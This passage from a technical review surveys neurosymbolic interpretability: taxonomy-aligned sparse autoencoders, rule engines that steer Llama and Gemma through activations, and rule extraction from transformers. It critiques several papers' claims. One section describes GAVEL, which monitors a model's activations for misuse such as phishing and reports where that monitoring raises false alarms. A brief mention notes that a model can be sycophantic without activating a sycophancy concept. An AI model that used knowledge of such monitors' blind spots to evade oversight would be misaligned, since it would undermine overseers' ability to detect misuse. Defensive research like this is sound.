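AlignSAE's slots have no relations to one another, and its loss would interfere with any that were added. The slots' probabilities add up to 1, so a "cow" slot and a "mammal" slot in the same list would compete for probability on every question about cows.

A direct way to build "if cow, then mammal" into an SAE is to let the specific feature be active only when the general one is. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly small set of general features and gives each one a small SAE for specific cases. A general feature might represent "dog", and its SAE the breeds. The design follows the category geometry that Park and colleagues reported, so the doubts about that geometry weaken the motivation for the design, but they don't necessarily mean it performs worse.

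*Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a similar design, called HiSAE. An encoder computes the activations of the general features and keeps only the few largest. For each general feature kept, a separate sub-encoder takes the same input and selects a few specific features. The reconstruction adds up both levels. A specific feature contributes only when its parent general feature is active, so the rule "if child, then parent" always holds.

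However, the rule can also hold between unrelated features. A feature that is active on nearly every token satisfies it as the parent of almost any other feature, because "if A then B" is true whenever B is true. In *Tree SAE*, Cao and Thai (2026) found that pairing features by activation alone often matches a "parent" and a "child" with unrelated meanings. They add a condition on how the two levels reconstruct the hidden state, and report that the resulting SAE learns hierarchical pairs much better than existing SAEs.

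These SAEs learn their own hierarchies, so anyone who needs a "cow" feature under a "mammal" feature still has to search for both and check that they exist.

### One SAE for each level of a taxonomy

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, combine AlignSAE's named slots with a taxonomy that people supply. They train a stack of SAEs, one for each level. Their animal taxonomy has 18 animals at the bottom, six classes in the middle (mammal, bird, amphibian, fish, insect and mollusc), and vertebrates and invertebrates at the top. The question "How many years does a cow typically live?" passes through the stack like this:

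1. GPT-2 processes the question, and the animal-level SAE reads the hidden state at the last token. Its "cow" slot should be the most active.
2. The animal-level SAE rebuilds the hidden state from its features.
3. The class-level SAE reads this reconstruction instead of the original. Its "mammal" slot should be the most active.
4. The top-level SAE reads the class-level SAE's reconstruction, and its "vertebrate" slot should be the most active.

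The training questions have labels only for the animal, so the higher SAEs need targets from somewhere else. The method turns the animal slots' activations into probabilities, adds them up within each class, and makes the class with the largest total the target. Suppose that early in training the animal-level SAE gives these (invented) probabilities for the question about the cow:

| Animal slot | Class | Probability |
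|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Bird | 0.35 |
| Cow | Mammal | 0.30 |
| Antelope | Mammal | 0.20 |
| Bat | Mammal | 0.10 |
| The other 14 together | Various | 0.05 |

The probabilities of the mammals add up to 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, so no other class can exceed 0.40. The target for the class-level SAE is therefore "mammal", even though "eagle" is the most probable single animal. If the class-level SAE gives "mammal" a probability of 0.5, its loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and training raises that probability. The same procedure then adds up the class probabilities to choose between "vertebrate" and "invertebrate".

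If the animal-level SAE had put 0.70 on "eagle", the target would have been "bird", and training would have taught the wrong class. Once the animal-level SAE recognises cows, the sum always selects "mammal", which looking up the cow in the taxonomy would give without any sum. So the rule supplies only a label, as it did in the semantic loss when the "if" part was known to be true.

A question contains a property (lifespan) as well as an animal, so each SAE also has 20 slots for properties, with their own matching loss. Two penalties discourage the animal slots from correlating with the property slots and the free features. A final loss trains the slots to predict the answer. For "mammal", the answer to a lifespan question is the set of lifespans of the three mammals below it.

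Before freezing GPT-2, the researchers trained it on the facts and on questions such as "Is a cow a mammal?" until it answered all of them correctly. TaxoSAE therefore reads a model that has just learned the same taxonomy. The experiments don't show what the slots would do in a model that had the categories wrong.

### Reading categories

The second dataset, Bio, is a hierarchy of relations instead of animals. "Birth city" falls under "place of birth", which falls under "life places". It has 18 specific relations, six classes and three top-level categories, and its questions are about 20 invented people.

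Guo and colleagues asked the frozen model questions and checked whether the right slot was the most active. The baselines were stacks of SAEs trained without labels, at least above the bottom level. The best baselines then used labels to pick the feature that responded most distinctly to each concept.

| The question is about | Slot that should be active | Bio: TaxoSAE | Bio: best baseline | Animal: TaxoSAE | Animal: best baseline |
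|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific concept (birth city, cow) | Its class | 100.0% | 82.1% | 86.9% | 53.1% |
| A class (place of birth, mammal) | That class | 69.8% | 61.4% | 47.9% | 22.5% |
| A class | Its top-level category | 92.0% | 60.7% | 86.6% | 64.7% |
| A top-level category (life places, vertebrate) | That category | 87.8% | 69.2% | 50.6% | 45.4% |

The SAEs were not trained on questions about classes or top-level categories, so the last three rows test whether the slots generalise. They mostly do, but they fail in the bottom right of the table. With only two top-level animal categories, guessing would score 50%.

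Most of the gap between 92.0% and 60.7% comes from training with labels, and the stack adds little beyond that for reading categories. Guo and colleagues trained a flat version of AlignSAE, a single SAE with slots for all three levels and a label at each. It scored 89.0% on the same test and 91.7% on questions about top-level categories, where TaxoSAE scored 87.8%.

### Editing them

The stack makes more difference when someone edits a concept. In a swap, the researchers set one slot to zero, raise another, and let GPT-2 continue from the rebuilt hidden state. Swapping "cow" for "eagle" in "What covers a cow's body?" should produce "feathers". A swap between classes has to produce all the answers that belong to the new class. These are the Bio results:

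| | Specific concept swapped | Class swapped |
|---|---|---|
| TaxoSAE | 84.7% | 41.8% |
| Best SAE trained without labels | 81.8% | 12.2% |
| Hybrid: TaxoSAE's bottom level, upper levels without labels | 84.7% | 16.3% |
| Flat AlignSAE | 5.5% | 18.3% |

TaxoSAE beats the hybrid by 25.5 percentage points for classes. On the animal data it scores 27.6% against 25.5% for the best baseline, a lead of only 2.1 points. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points that Guo and colleagues found when they retrained TaxoSAE from different random starts.

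After every swap of a specific concept, TaxoSAE's class-level slots switched to the new concept's class. The flat SAE's class-level slots never switched, because the researchers edited one level at a time and left those slots at the old value. In the animal example, the edited hidden state would describe an eagle that was still a mammal, so the wrong answers aren't surprising. A program that followed the taxonomy and changed all three levels of the flat SAE together might close much of the gap, using an explicit rule in place of the stack.

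TaxoSAE could also suppress one concept without much damage to the others. When the researchers turned down a concept's slot, accuracy on questions about that concept fell to 0–2%, while accuracy on other questions stayed at 91–100%. Turning down the best unsupervised feature for a class also reduced accuracy on other questions to 43% for animals and 60% for Bio.

Removing the taxonomy loss cut accuracy at reading a class's top-level category on Bio from 92.0% to 4.0%, and specific swaps fell from 84.7% to 1.3%. The loss both enforces rules such as "if cow, then mammal" and ties each bottom-level concept to its slot. Without it, the bottom-level slots scored 0% on their own concepts. The result therefore shows that slots need labels, but not how much the rules themselves contribute.

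### Animals without a slot

The most useful result is for animals that were not in TaxoSAE's training data. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-2 about 24 of them, four for each class, including the pig, the newt and the squid. No animal-level slot fits a pig, so the "cow" slot usually activated most strongly, though less than it would for a cow. The class-level SAE still picked the right class for 63.9% of questions, compared with 26.0% for the best baseline and 16.7% for guessing. The gain on unseen relations in Bio was smaller, at 91.4% against 75.9%.

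The method placed twelve of the 24 animals correctly at least 99% of the time. Its errors were concentrated on a few animals that it mostly misplaced, including the sparrow, the owl, the goldfish and the ant, so the average describes neither group well. A developer would still save a lot of labelling if this held for larger taxonomies, since only some members of each category would need a slot.

The taxonomies so far are small, with at most 18 bottom-level concepts, and each concept has only one parent. Real categories overlap. A bat is both a mammal and a flying animal, but a loss that makes classes compete for a single probability can't assign it fully to both. The models are small too. Guo and colleagues repeated the Bio test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. TaxoSAE again read top-level categories well, at 88.9% against 56.2% for the best baseline, but class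 swaps worked only 13.7% of the time. That result came from a middle layer chosen without tuning, and a later layer reached 36.5%.

TaxoSAE's coherence is also a property of the SAE rather than of GPT-2, which stays frozen. GPT-2's own representation of "cow" is therefore as stable as before, and its answers don't change unless someone edits a slot. TaxoSAE computes the slots from a single hidden state at the end of a short question, so persistence through a long text is untested.

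### Naming neurons by deduction

A class hierarchy can also help people label the parts of a trained network. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues) uses a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia to label neurons in an image network that classifies scenes. Its method, concept induction, takes images that activate a neuron as positive examples and images that don't as negative examples. It then searches the hierarchy for a class description that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Because the search uses formal logic, a reader can check how it arrived at a label. The usual alternative is to get labels from another neural network, which is itself hard to inspect.

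A label can fit the examples and still mislead, since a neuron labelled "sky" may respond to every picture of the sky but also to rivers and skyscrapers. Dalal and colleagues therefore attach an error margin to each label, which indicates how likely an image that activates the neuron is to show the labelled concept. They checked the margins using judgements from online workers. When they replaced the deduction with GPT-4, people found its labels easier to understand than the deduced ones, though labels written by humans were better still.

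Here the taxonomy constrains only the neurons' labels. "If cow, then mammal" is true of the labels, but a neuron labelled "mammal" may stay inactive on a picture of a cow. The experiments also used an image network, whose neurons may be easier to match to everyday categories than a language model's.

### Neurons or features

SAEs became popular because researchers thought that single neurons mixed too many unrelated concepts to be useful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.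 The paper attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons spreading from one concept to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the targeted neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of the neurons written by AI agents, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage rather than on random text. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

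An outside study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has one clear meaning, a person reading the largest model would have to interpret hundreds of thousands of them for every token.

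For category rules, the harder problem is finding neurons whose meanings correspond to categories. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap study what each neuron adds to the hidden state instead of what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. That meaning is clear, but it can't be the "if" part of a rule about categories, because one John is a person and the other is a program. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact, so there may be no single neuron for "this is a cow".

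Cammarata's results with image networks suggest that the "then" part of a rule could also be missing. In small networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, but in larger networks it split into neurons for specific kinds. If a large model has no neuron for cars in general, the rule "if taxi, then car" has nothing to activate.

A supervised slot avoids both problems because people decide in advance what it stands for. In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labelled training may remain the better way to detect a chosen category, even if neurons prove to be better units for explaining how a model works. The taxonomy loss could in principle apply to slots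 that read neuron activations directly, but Guo and colleagues compared TaxoSAE only with other SAEs.

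## Applying logical rules to a model's activations as it runs

TaxoSAE learns its taxonomy during training, so changing a category requires retraining. A small program outside the network can instead apply rules to the model's active concepts and steer its output. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ActivationReasoning*. It works with SAEs that other researchers had already trained, without changing the weights of the model or the SAE.

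They tried it on two open models. They applied an SAE with about 262,000 features to the hidden states after layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, and one with about 131,000 features to the hidden states after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

### From features to propositions

The system needs a dictionary of concepts, in which each entry has a name such as "bridge", a way of computing a score from the SAE's features, and a threshold. The simplest score is the activation of one feature. A weighted average of several features is more useful when each captures only a fragment of the concept. If a concept depends on a combination of features, the system can use a small decision tree, which checks one feature after another and ends with a probability that the concept is present. A tree for "hate speech" could require features for slurs and for stereotypes, and rule out text that only discusses them in a classroom.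 An average with positive weights can't rule out such text, because no feature can lower the score.

To find the features for "bridge", the researchers start from text in which each token is labelled "bridge" or not. For each feature, they compute its average activation on the "bridge" tokens and subtract its average on the rest. The single-feature version uses the feature with the largest difference, and the weighted set uses the few features with the largest differences. They train the decision tree on the same labels.

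The threshold τ is the value that maximises balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "bridge" tokens detected + share of other tokens left alone)

Suppose three "bridge" tokens score 6, 5 and 1, and four other tokens score 2, 0, 0 and 0. A threshold of 5 detects two of the three bridge tokens with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. A threshold of 1 detects all three with one false alarm, for 0.88, so the system selects 1. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure because hardly any tokens in real text are about bridges, so a detector that never activated would be right almost every time.

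While the model runs, the SAE encodes each token's hidden state and the system keeps only the strongest few features. It computes the score a of every concept and records

A = max(a − τ, 0)

A positive value makes the proposition true at that token. Some concepts, such as sarcasm, may not be visible at any one token, so the system can also average the scores over the whole text before subtracting the threshold.

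### A chain from one word to an answer

Users write the rules. One example from the paper is "if bridge and San Francisco and USA, then Golden Gate Bridge", which produces a concept for which the dictionary may have no feature. The engine runs forward chaining on the true propositions. The system can then steer the model towards a conclusion c by changing the hidden state h to

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · (D꜀w) / ‖D꜀‖

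D꜀ contains the directions that the SAE's decoder assigns to the features of c, w contains their weights, and α sets the strength. With a single feature, the added vector points in that feature's direction and is α times as long as the hidden state. If h has a length of 100 and α is 0.5, the system adds a vector of length 50.

PrOntoQA, a test of deduction, describes imaginary creatures so that a model can't rely on facts from its training. In one puzzle, the question is whether "Alex is not fast" is true. The puzzle has two dozen or so statements, most of them irrelevant. The system handles it like this:

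1. The engine receives the puzzle's statements as rules, including "if Alex, then lempus".
2. Llama receives only the question. At the token "Alex", the features for that name give a score above the threshold, so "Alex" becomes a true proposition.
3. The engine chains forward from Alex to lempus, and then takes five hops: from lempus to vumpus, shumpus, impus, zumpus and finally "not fast".
4. The conclusion agrees with the question, so the answer should be "True". This comparison is an extra step that the puzzle's list of rules doesn't contain.
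5. The system adds a "True" vector to Llama's hidden states with α = 0.5, and Llama writes "True".

The researchers picked the "True" and "False" vectors by hand from the SAE's decoder.

### Accuracy on three reasoning tests

Rail2Country, which Helff and colleagues created, describes a train whose cars have the colours of a national flag and asks for the country. In one version the cars are "painted red". In the other, similes replace some of the colours, as in "painted like a tomato". ProverQA contains logic problems that language models wrote in everyday language, with the answers "true", "false" and "uncertain". These are the percentages of right answers:

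| Test | Llama alone | Llama with rules | Llama, step by step | Gemma alone | Gemma with rules | Gemma, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 1 hop | 51.0 | 95.0 | 92.4 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 96.9 |
| PrOntoQA, 3 hops | 50.8 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| PrOntoQA, 5 hops | 50.3 | 95.3 | 70.5 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 60.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours | 41.0 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
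| Rail2Country, similes | 29.7 | 62.7 | 83.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 75.4 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| ProverQA, medium | 33.6 | 91.0 | 64.0 | 29.8 | 91.4 | 66.6 |
| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 43.4 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 49.6 |

The "alone" columns, the baseline in the paper's main results, come from base models that answered immediately. Base models haven't been trained to follow instructions, and these two did no better than guessing on PrOntoQA's true-or-false questions. The instruction-tuned Llama, also answering immediately, scored 71.0% at one hop and 58.5% at five. The "step by step" columns come from an appendix, where the instruction-tuned models wrote out their reasoning and the researchers combined four sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy a great deal, and it beat the rule system on both versions of Rail2Country with Llama and on one-hop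 PrOntoQA with Gemma.

Larger models also did worse on long chains. GPT-4o, answering directly, scored highest on one-hop PrOntoQA, at 97.3%, but fell to 66.4% at five hops. The comparison models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do much better.

The rule system takes less time than written reasoning. On Rail2Country, Llama took 0.11 seconds per question alone, 0.37 with the rules and 1.65 when it reasoned step by step, while a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 took 15.0. Llama took about 3.4 times as long with the rules as without them, though the paper calls the rule system "only marginally slower than the plain baseline". The distilled DeepSeek model scored 83.7% on the same test, nine points above Llama with rules, so the paper is wrong to state that the rule system beat every alternative in this comparison on accuracy.

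### Why accuracy stays flat as chains get longer

With the rule system, accuracy on PrOntoQA hardly changes between one hop and five. The set-up makes this almost inevitable, though Helff and colleagues take it as evidence that reasoning over activations scales robustly. The engine received the puzzle in symbols and the language model received only the question, so Llama never processes the word "lempus" in the example above. All five hops take place in the engine, which applies rules without error, so mistakes can't compound along the chain. The unaided models had to work from the puzzle as text.

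Llama itself only has to recognize "Alex" and respond to the steering vector, which is equally hard however long the chain is. Gemma's scores are consistent with this explanation, since it answered 93.5% of questions correctly at every chain length.

The researchers tested whether the symbols alone explained the gain by giving the instruction-tuned models the same rules as structured text. Llama still scored about 50% on PrOntoQA, which shows that a small model can't apply the rules by itself. A more informative control would give the engine the words of the question without using the language model. PrOntoQA's questions are so regular that a program could find "Alex" and "not fast" by matching text, and it might well score higher than 95%. For a symbolic system, the hard part of such problems is usually turning ordinary sentences into rules, which the researchers had done in advance.

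ProverQA has more varied language, but the engine again received the context as rules. The researchers also built the concept dictionary from every proposition in the dataset, so the possible propositions were fixed beforehand and the system mostly had to recognise the one in the question. The hard problems shouldn't be any harder for a rule engine, so the drop to about 70% on them needs explaining, but the paper doesn't separate errors in recognition from errors in steering or in the rules.

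The results also depend on fine tuning. Helff and colleagues varied the steering strength α for Gemma on five-hop PrOntoQA:

| α | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.8% | 75.0% | 93.7% | 77.0% | 34.6% |

At either end, Gemma did worse than with no steering, presumably because it often wrote something other than "True" or "False". Accuracy was 37.5% with three features per concept, 93.7% with seven and 81.3% with eleven. The paper describes this as stable performance across a broad range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The best settings in this test were two features per token and seven per concept, but the paper describes the main experiment as using seven per token and two per concept, so one of them is probably reversed. The choice of threshold and layer mattered much less.

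*ActivationReasoning* appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. There seems to be no independent replication yet. Because the method works well only within a narrow range of settings, a replication on other models would be more useful than another benchmark.

### Colours, similes and countries

Helff and colleagues measured detection and final answers separately on Rail2Country, which shows more clearly where the system fails. When the text stated the colours outright, the system detected all of them in both models, but Llama named the wrong country for a quarter of the trains. It was wrong about every Austrian train and 95% of the Nigerian ones. Gemma got all of these right with the same rules, so the steering probably caused Llama's errors.

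Steering sometimes made Llama less accurate. Applying the rules cut its accuracy on Spanish and Egyptian trains from 100% to 35% each. Llama had probably been favouring a few countries regardless of the colours, so the perfect scores may have been luck. Still, it got most of these trains wrong with steering, even though the engine had the right colours and the right rule.

A feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compared choosing SAE features to control a model's reasoning strategy by how strongly they activate on relevant keywords with choosing them by how much they change the model's next-token scores. The second method raised the share of chosen features that worked by 28%, but only 61% worked in one model and 52% in another. ActivationReasoning selects features by activation and steers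 with the same dictionary entries.

The printed rules also leave out the order of the cars. Italy's rule is "if green and white and red", Hungary's is "if red and white and green", and Bulgaria's is "if white and green and red". These three conditions are logically identical, because the order of terms joined by "and" doesn't matter. Nigeria's "green and white and green" reduces to "green and white", which is also true of an Irish train. The system told Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria apart in practice, so it must use the order of the cars somehow. Stating that order properly would take a richer logic, in which a rule can refer to "the first car".

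The plain SAE baseline's colour detection fell from 95% in Llama and 75% in Gemma to zero on every simile, including "like a ruby" and "like fresh snow". The full system, which uses weighted sets of features, detected the colour in 93% of similes in Llama and 91% in Gemma. Detection was at or near 100% for most similes, but the rate for "like a banana" as yellow in Gemma was only 12%.

It is unclear how far this would generalise. The test contained only ten similes. The researchers found their candidate features with plain colour words but made the final selection on a validation set. If that set included the same ten similes, the system could have learned to include features active on "tomato" in its "red" set, but might not have recognised a simile outside the ten, such as "the colour of a fire engine".

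Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suggest why features respond to particular words. Suppose a hidden state has a constant cue component of strength 1 and a variable component, also of total length 1, spread over 100 perpendicular directions. An SAE with a sparsity penalty shrinks every activation by a fixed amount, say 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but the variable component has a typical strength of only about 0.1 in each direction, so nearly all of it shrinks to zero. Their theorem bounds the share of its squared length that survives at about 5% on average. An SAE can therefore lose most of what makes up a concept and keep a word that usually comes with it.

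Ma and colleagues tested this on features that earlier researchers would have chosen as "reasoning features" because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. ActivationReasoning chooses its features in a similar way. They took a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. For the remaining features, a language model wrote paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated the feature. "Reasoning" is a much vaguer concept than "red", so these percentages don't carry over to Rail2Country, but a "red" feature that is active on the word "red" and not on a mention of a tomato would also be tracking words instead of the concept.

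### Rules for unsafe text

The fourth test, BeaverTails, covers 14 categories of harmful text, and each rule has a single step, such as "if terrorism, then unsafe". The researchers used only Llama. The scores show how often the proposition "unsafe" was correctly true or false after the engine had applied the rules, not what Llama wrote. They are balanced accuracies, so guessing scores 50%:

| Method | Average over 14 categories | Terrorism | Hate speech | Misinformation |
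|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE feature | 57.9% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 50.7% |
| One feature per concept | 73.4% | 52.2% | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Weighted set | 79.2% | 72.4% | 79.7% | 51.1% |
| Decision tree | 83.0% | 86.0% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

Logic adds little here, since a rule that turns any harmful category into "unsafe" is close to a definition. The gains come from better ways of reading the features, which the decision trees learned from about 3,700 labelled examples. The trees were not compared with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels. Misinformation was hard to detect with every method. Rules can't make up for a concept that the features don't contain, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the SAE has no feature that corresponds well to misinformation.

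In *GAVEL*, a later system, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) avoid this dependence by training their own detectors. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxation. For each element, they had GPT-4.1 write a few hundred example sentences. They then asked the monitored model to think about the element while revising each sentence, and recorded the outputs of its attention layers. Finally, they trained a small classifier on these outputs to recognise the elements token by token.

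Users combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not". One phishing rule applies when the model is creating content and is either telling someone to click on something, asking them to provide something, or dealing with personal information. Because the rules are separate from the classifier, users can rewrite them without retraining it, and share them as security teams share rules for detecting malware.

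GAVEL monitored Mistral-7B for nine kinds of misuse, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.96. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse averaged 0.92. The gap was largest in phishing, where the category classifier raised false alarms on 35% of harmless but related conversations and GAVEL on almost none. This comparison is better evidence for the value of rules than the BeaverTails results, because both systems use the same kind of activations and only GAVEL combines smaller concepts. GAVEL added 0.6% to the running time.

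However, GPT-4.1 also wrote the test conversations, and everyday text was harder. On 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, the false-alarm rate was 8.8% in one and 0.8% in the other. One likely cause is that an element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation. A user who asks for help with an email and later with an unrelated form that contains personal information could satisfy the phishing rule.

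### Stable concepts or a stable readout

GAVEL provides some evidence of invariance across languages. The researchers wrote the examples only in English, then tested four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. The system caught between 86% and 98% of cases in those two languages, compared with between 86% and 100% in English. This suggests that the model already represents "taxation" or "making a threat" in much the same way in all three languages, and that the detector can use this similarity, which GAVEL did not create.

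ActivationReasoning doesn't change the model's concepts either. Its weighted sets make the reading of "red" more consistent by drawing on more features, but they leave the model's hidden state at "tomato" unchanged. Persistence and coherence come from the logic engine, which stores propositions as symbols that don't drift. Once "Alex" is true, it stays true until the program ends, and "lempus" always brings "vumpus" with it. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs often fail to activate a general feature alongside a specific one. A rule can add the missing general proposition to the engine's list, but it doesn't change the features.

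The rule engine affects the model only at the end, through steering. For Gemma on ProverQA, the steering strength α was 10, which according to the formula adds a vector ten times as long as the hidden state. Very little of what Gemma had computed up to that layer can therefore have influenced the answer. The rule engine determined whether the answer was "true", "false" or "uncertain", and Gemma mostly printed the result. Helff and colleagues didn't test whether the model had gained a conclusion it could use. One could do so by steering it once, switching the engine off, and asking a follow-up question that depends on the conclusion.

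By contrast, the steering in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* changes how the model represents a syllogism and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. It uses small modules that can be switched on and off while the model runs. Step-by-step reasoning scored 12% to 64% lower than this steering, in relative terms. No symbolic engine guarantees the result, but any gain in accuracy comes from an improvement in the model's own reasoning.

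Turning activations into propositions also raises a problem that a better SAE wouldn't solve. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a model can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or without having that concept at all. Some features may stand for concepts, others for whole propositions, and others for properties of the system itself. Logical rules operate on propositions. The "red" feature will probably be active in "the train is red", "the train is not red" and "is the train red?", but only the first asserts that the train is red. Rail2Country avoids this problem because its descriptions only state the colours the cars have. Legal contracts and medical records are full of exceptions and denials, so a system that treated every active concept as a fact would derive false conclusions from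 them even if its logic were valid.

### Where the rules come from

People wrote all the rules in ActivationReasoning, so it only works on problems that someone has already formalised. One way round this limit is to reuse rules from elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match symbols across separate symbolic systems. It averages the features active on each symbol's text, gives less weight to features that respond to many symbols, and compares the results. If this works across fields, an engine could use formal libraries that experts have built over decades.

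Another way is to learn the rules from data. *From Semantics to Symbols*, a paper from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, does this in two stages with a system called CogN-Syn. A concept encoder first turns a text into scores for a fixed vocabulary of high-level concepts. Then a differentiable logic layer, which is a logic program with adjustable weights, learns a small number of rules that predict the answer from the concepts. A typical layer of this kind computes the truth of a rule as

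truth = Π [1 − wᵢ(1 − cᵢ)]

where cᵢ is the score of concept i and wᵢ, between 0 and 1, indicates how much the rule depends on it. As an invented example, take a restaurant review that scores 0.9 for "rude service", 0.8 for "cold food" and 0.1 for "long wait". If the weights are 1, 1 and 0, the truth is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72, and the rule reads "if rude service and cold food, then the review is negative". Training starts with weights between the two extremes and usually pushes them towards 0 or 1, so that a person can read off the rule at the end.

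The abstract describes CogN-Syn's performance as competitive with black-box models but includes no figures, so it's hard to judge how much the rules reduce accuracy. *CLMN* (2025), a related system that also learns graded rules over concepts, notes that its rule layer alone would predict badly because it ignores most of the information in the model's feature vectors. CLMN adds a final stage to improve the predictions, so the rule that a user sees is only part of the reason for the answer.

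### Whether the rules describe the model

A learned rule can describe the new system accurately and still be wrong about the language model behind it. CogN-Syn's rules describe exactly how its second stage turns concepts into an answer, but they don't show what the concept encoder responds to when it outputs "rude service". Although the paper presents the method as "deconstructing" the reasoning of LLMs, the rules also don't establish that the original model would have reached its answer the same way.

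Sawant and Krejčí make a similar point about rules extracted from image networks. Such rules often approximate the boundary between one answer and another, but the network may compute that boundary quite differently. One of their examples is a rule that an image shows a bathroom if the network detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This may separate bathrooms from kitchens well enough in a particular dataset, but on its own it would also classify a photograph of a forest as a bathroom, so it clearly doesn't describe what the network has learned about bathrooms.

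Agreement on ordinary examples is therefore weak evidence, and a better test changes the input. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) treats word combinations as symbolic concepts. For example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. The paper hides random words and checks whether the remaining concepts still predict the model's output. A rule that fits only the original sentences should fail on many of the masked ones. This test still covers only inputs and outputs, so two different internal computations could both pass.

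Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, follow the model's computation more closely by deriving rules from its weights. An attention head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Both steps use products of known matrices with the features' directions, so the researchers could calculate which pairs of input features make a given output feature more or less active. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Suppression rules are easy to miss when people label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, since the feature isn't active on the texts that suppress it.

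In GPT-2 small, about 100 rules of the promoting type described most features well. The researchers tested whether a rule could distinguish the 100 passages that most activated a feature from 100 that did not activate it, a fairly easy test. The rules also fit less well in later layers, which ActivationReasoning reads, and each feature there needed more rules. These rules concern pairs of word-like features, and no one has yet used the method to extract a rule such as "if bird, then animal" from a model that reasons over several steps.

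## Symbolic operations on vectors inside the network

ActivationReasoning gives its logic engine a list of active concepts, but a list can't record which concept plays which role. For example, 910 mod 213 (the remainder from dividing 910 by 213) is 58, but 213 mod 910 is 213, although both problems contain the same numbers and operation. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, keep track of the roles by translating a hidden state into one structured vector. A program reads the problem from that vector, computes the exact answer and writes it back into the hidden state before the model produces its next token.

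### Vectors as symbols

A vector symbolic algebra (VSA) is a set of operations for building structures out of vectors. Each symbol, such as the digit 9 or the role "hundreds digit", has its own long vector. Binding joins a role to a value and produces a new vector that resembles neither. Adding several bound pairs stores them all in one vector. Taking the dot product of a given vector with each known symbol's vector shows which symbol it most resembles.

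The tensor products that McCoy and colleagues found in trained networks also pair roles with values, but they take up a lot of space. Two vectors with 2,048 entries each would produce a table of 4.2 million numbers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith use a more compact VSA that Tony Plate described in 1995. It adds up the table's entries along diagonals that wrap round at the edges, so the result is only as long as the original vectors:

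(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ yₖ, where k = ((i − j) mod d) + 1

Here d is the length of the vectors. With d = 3, the three entries of x ⊛ y are

x₁y₁ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂

x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₃y₃

x₁y₃ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₁

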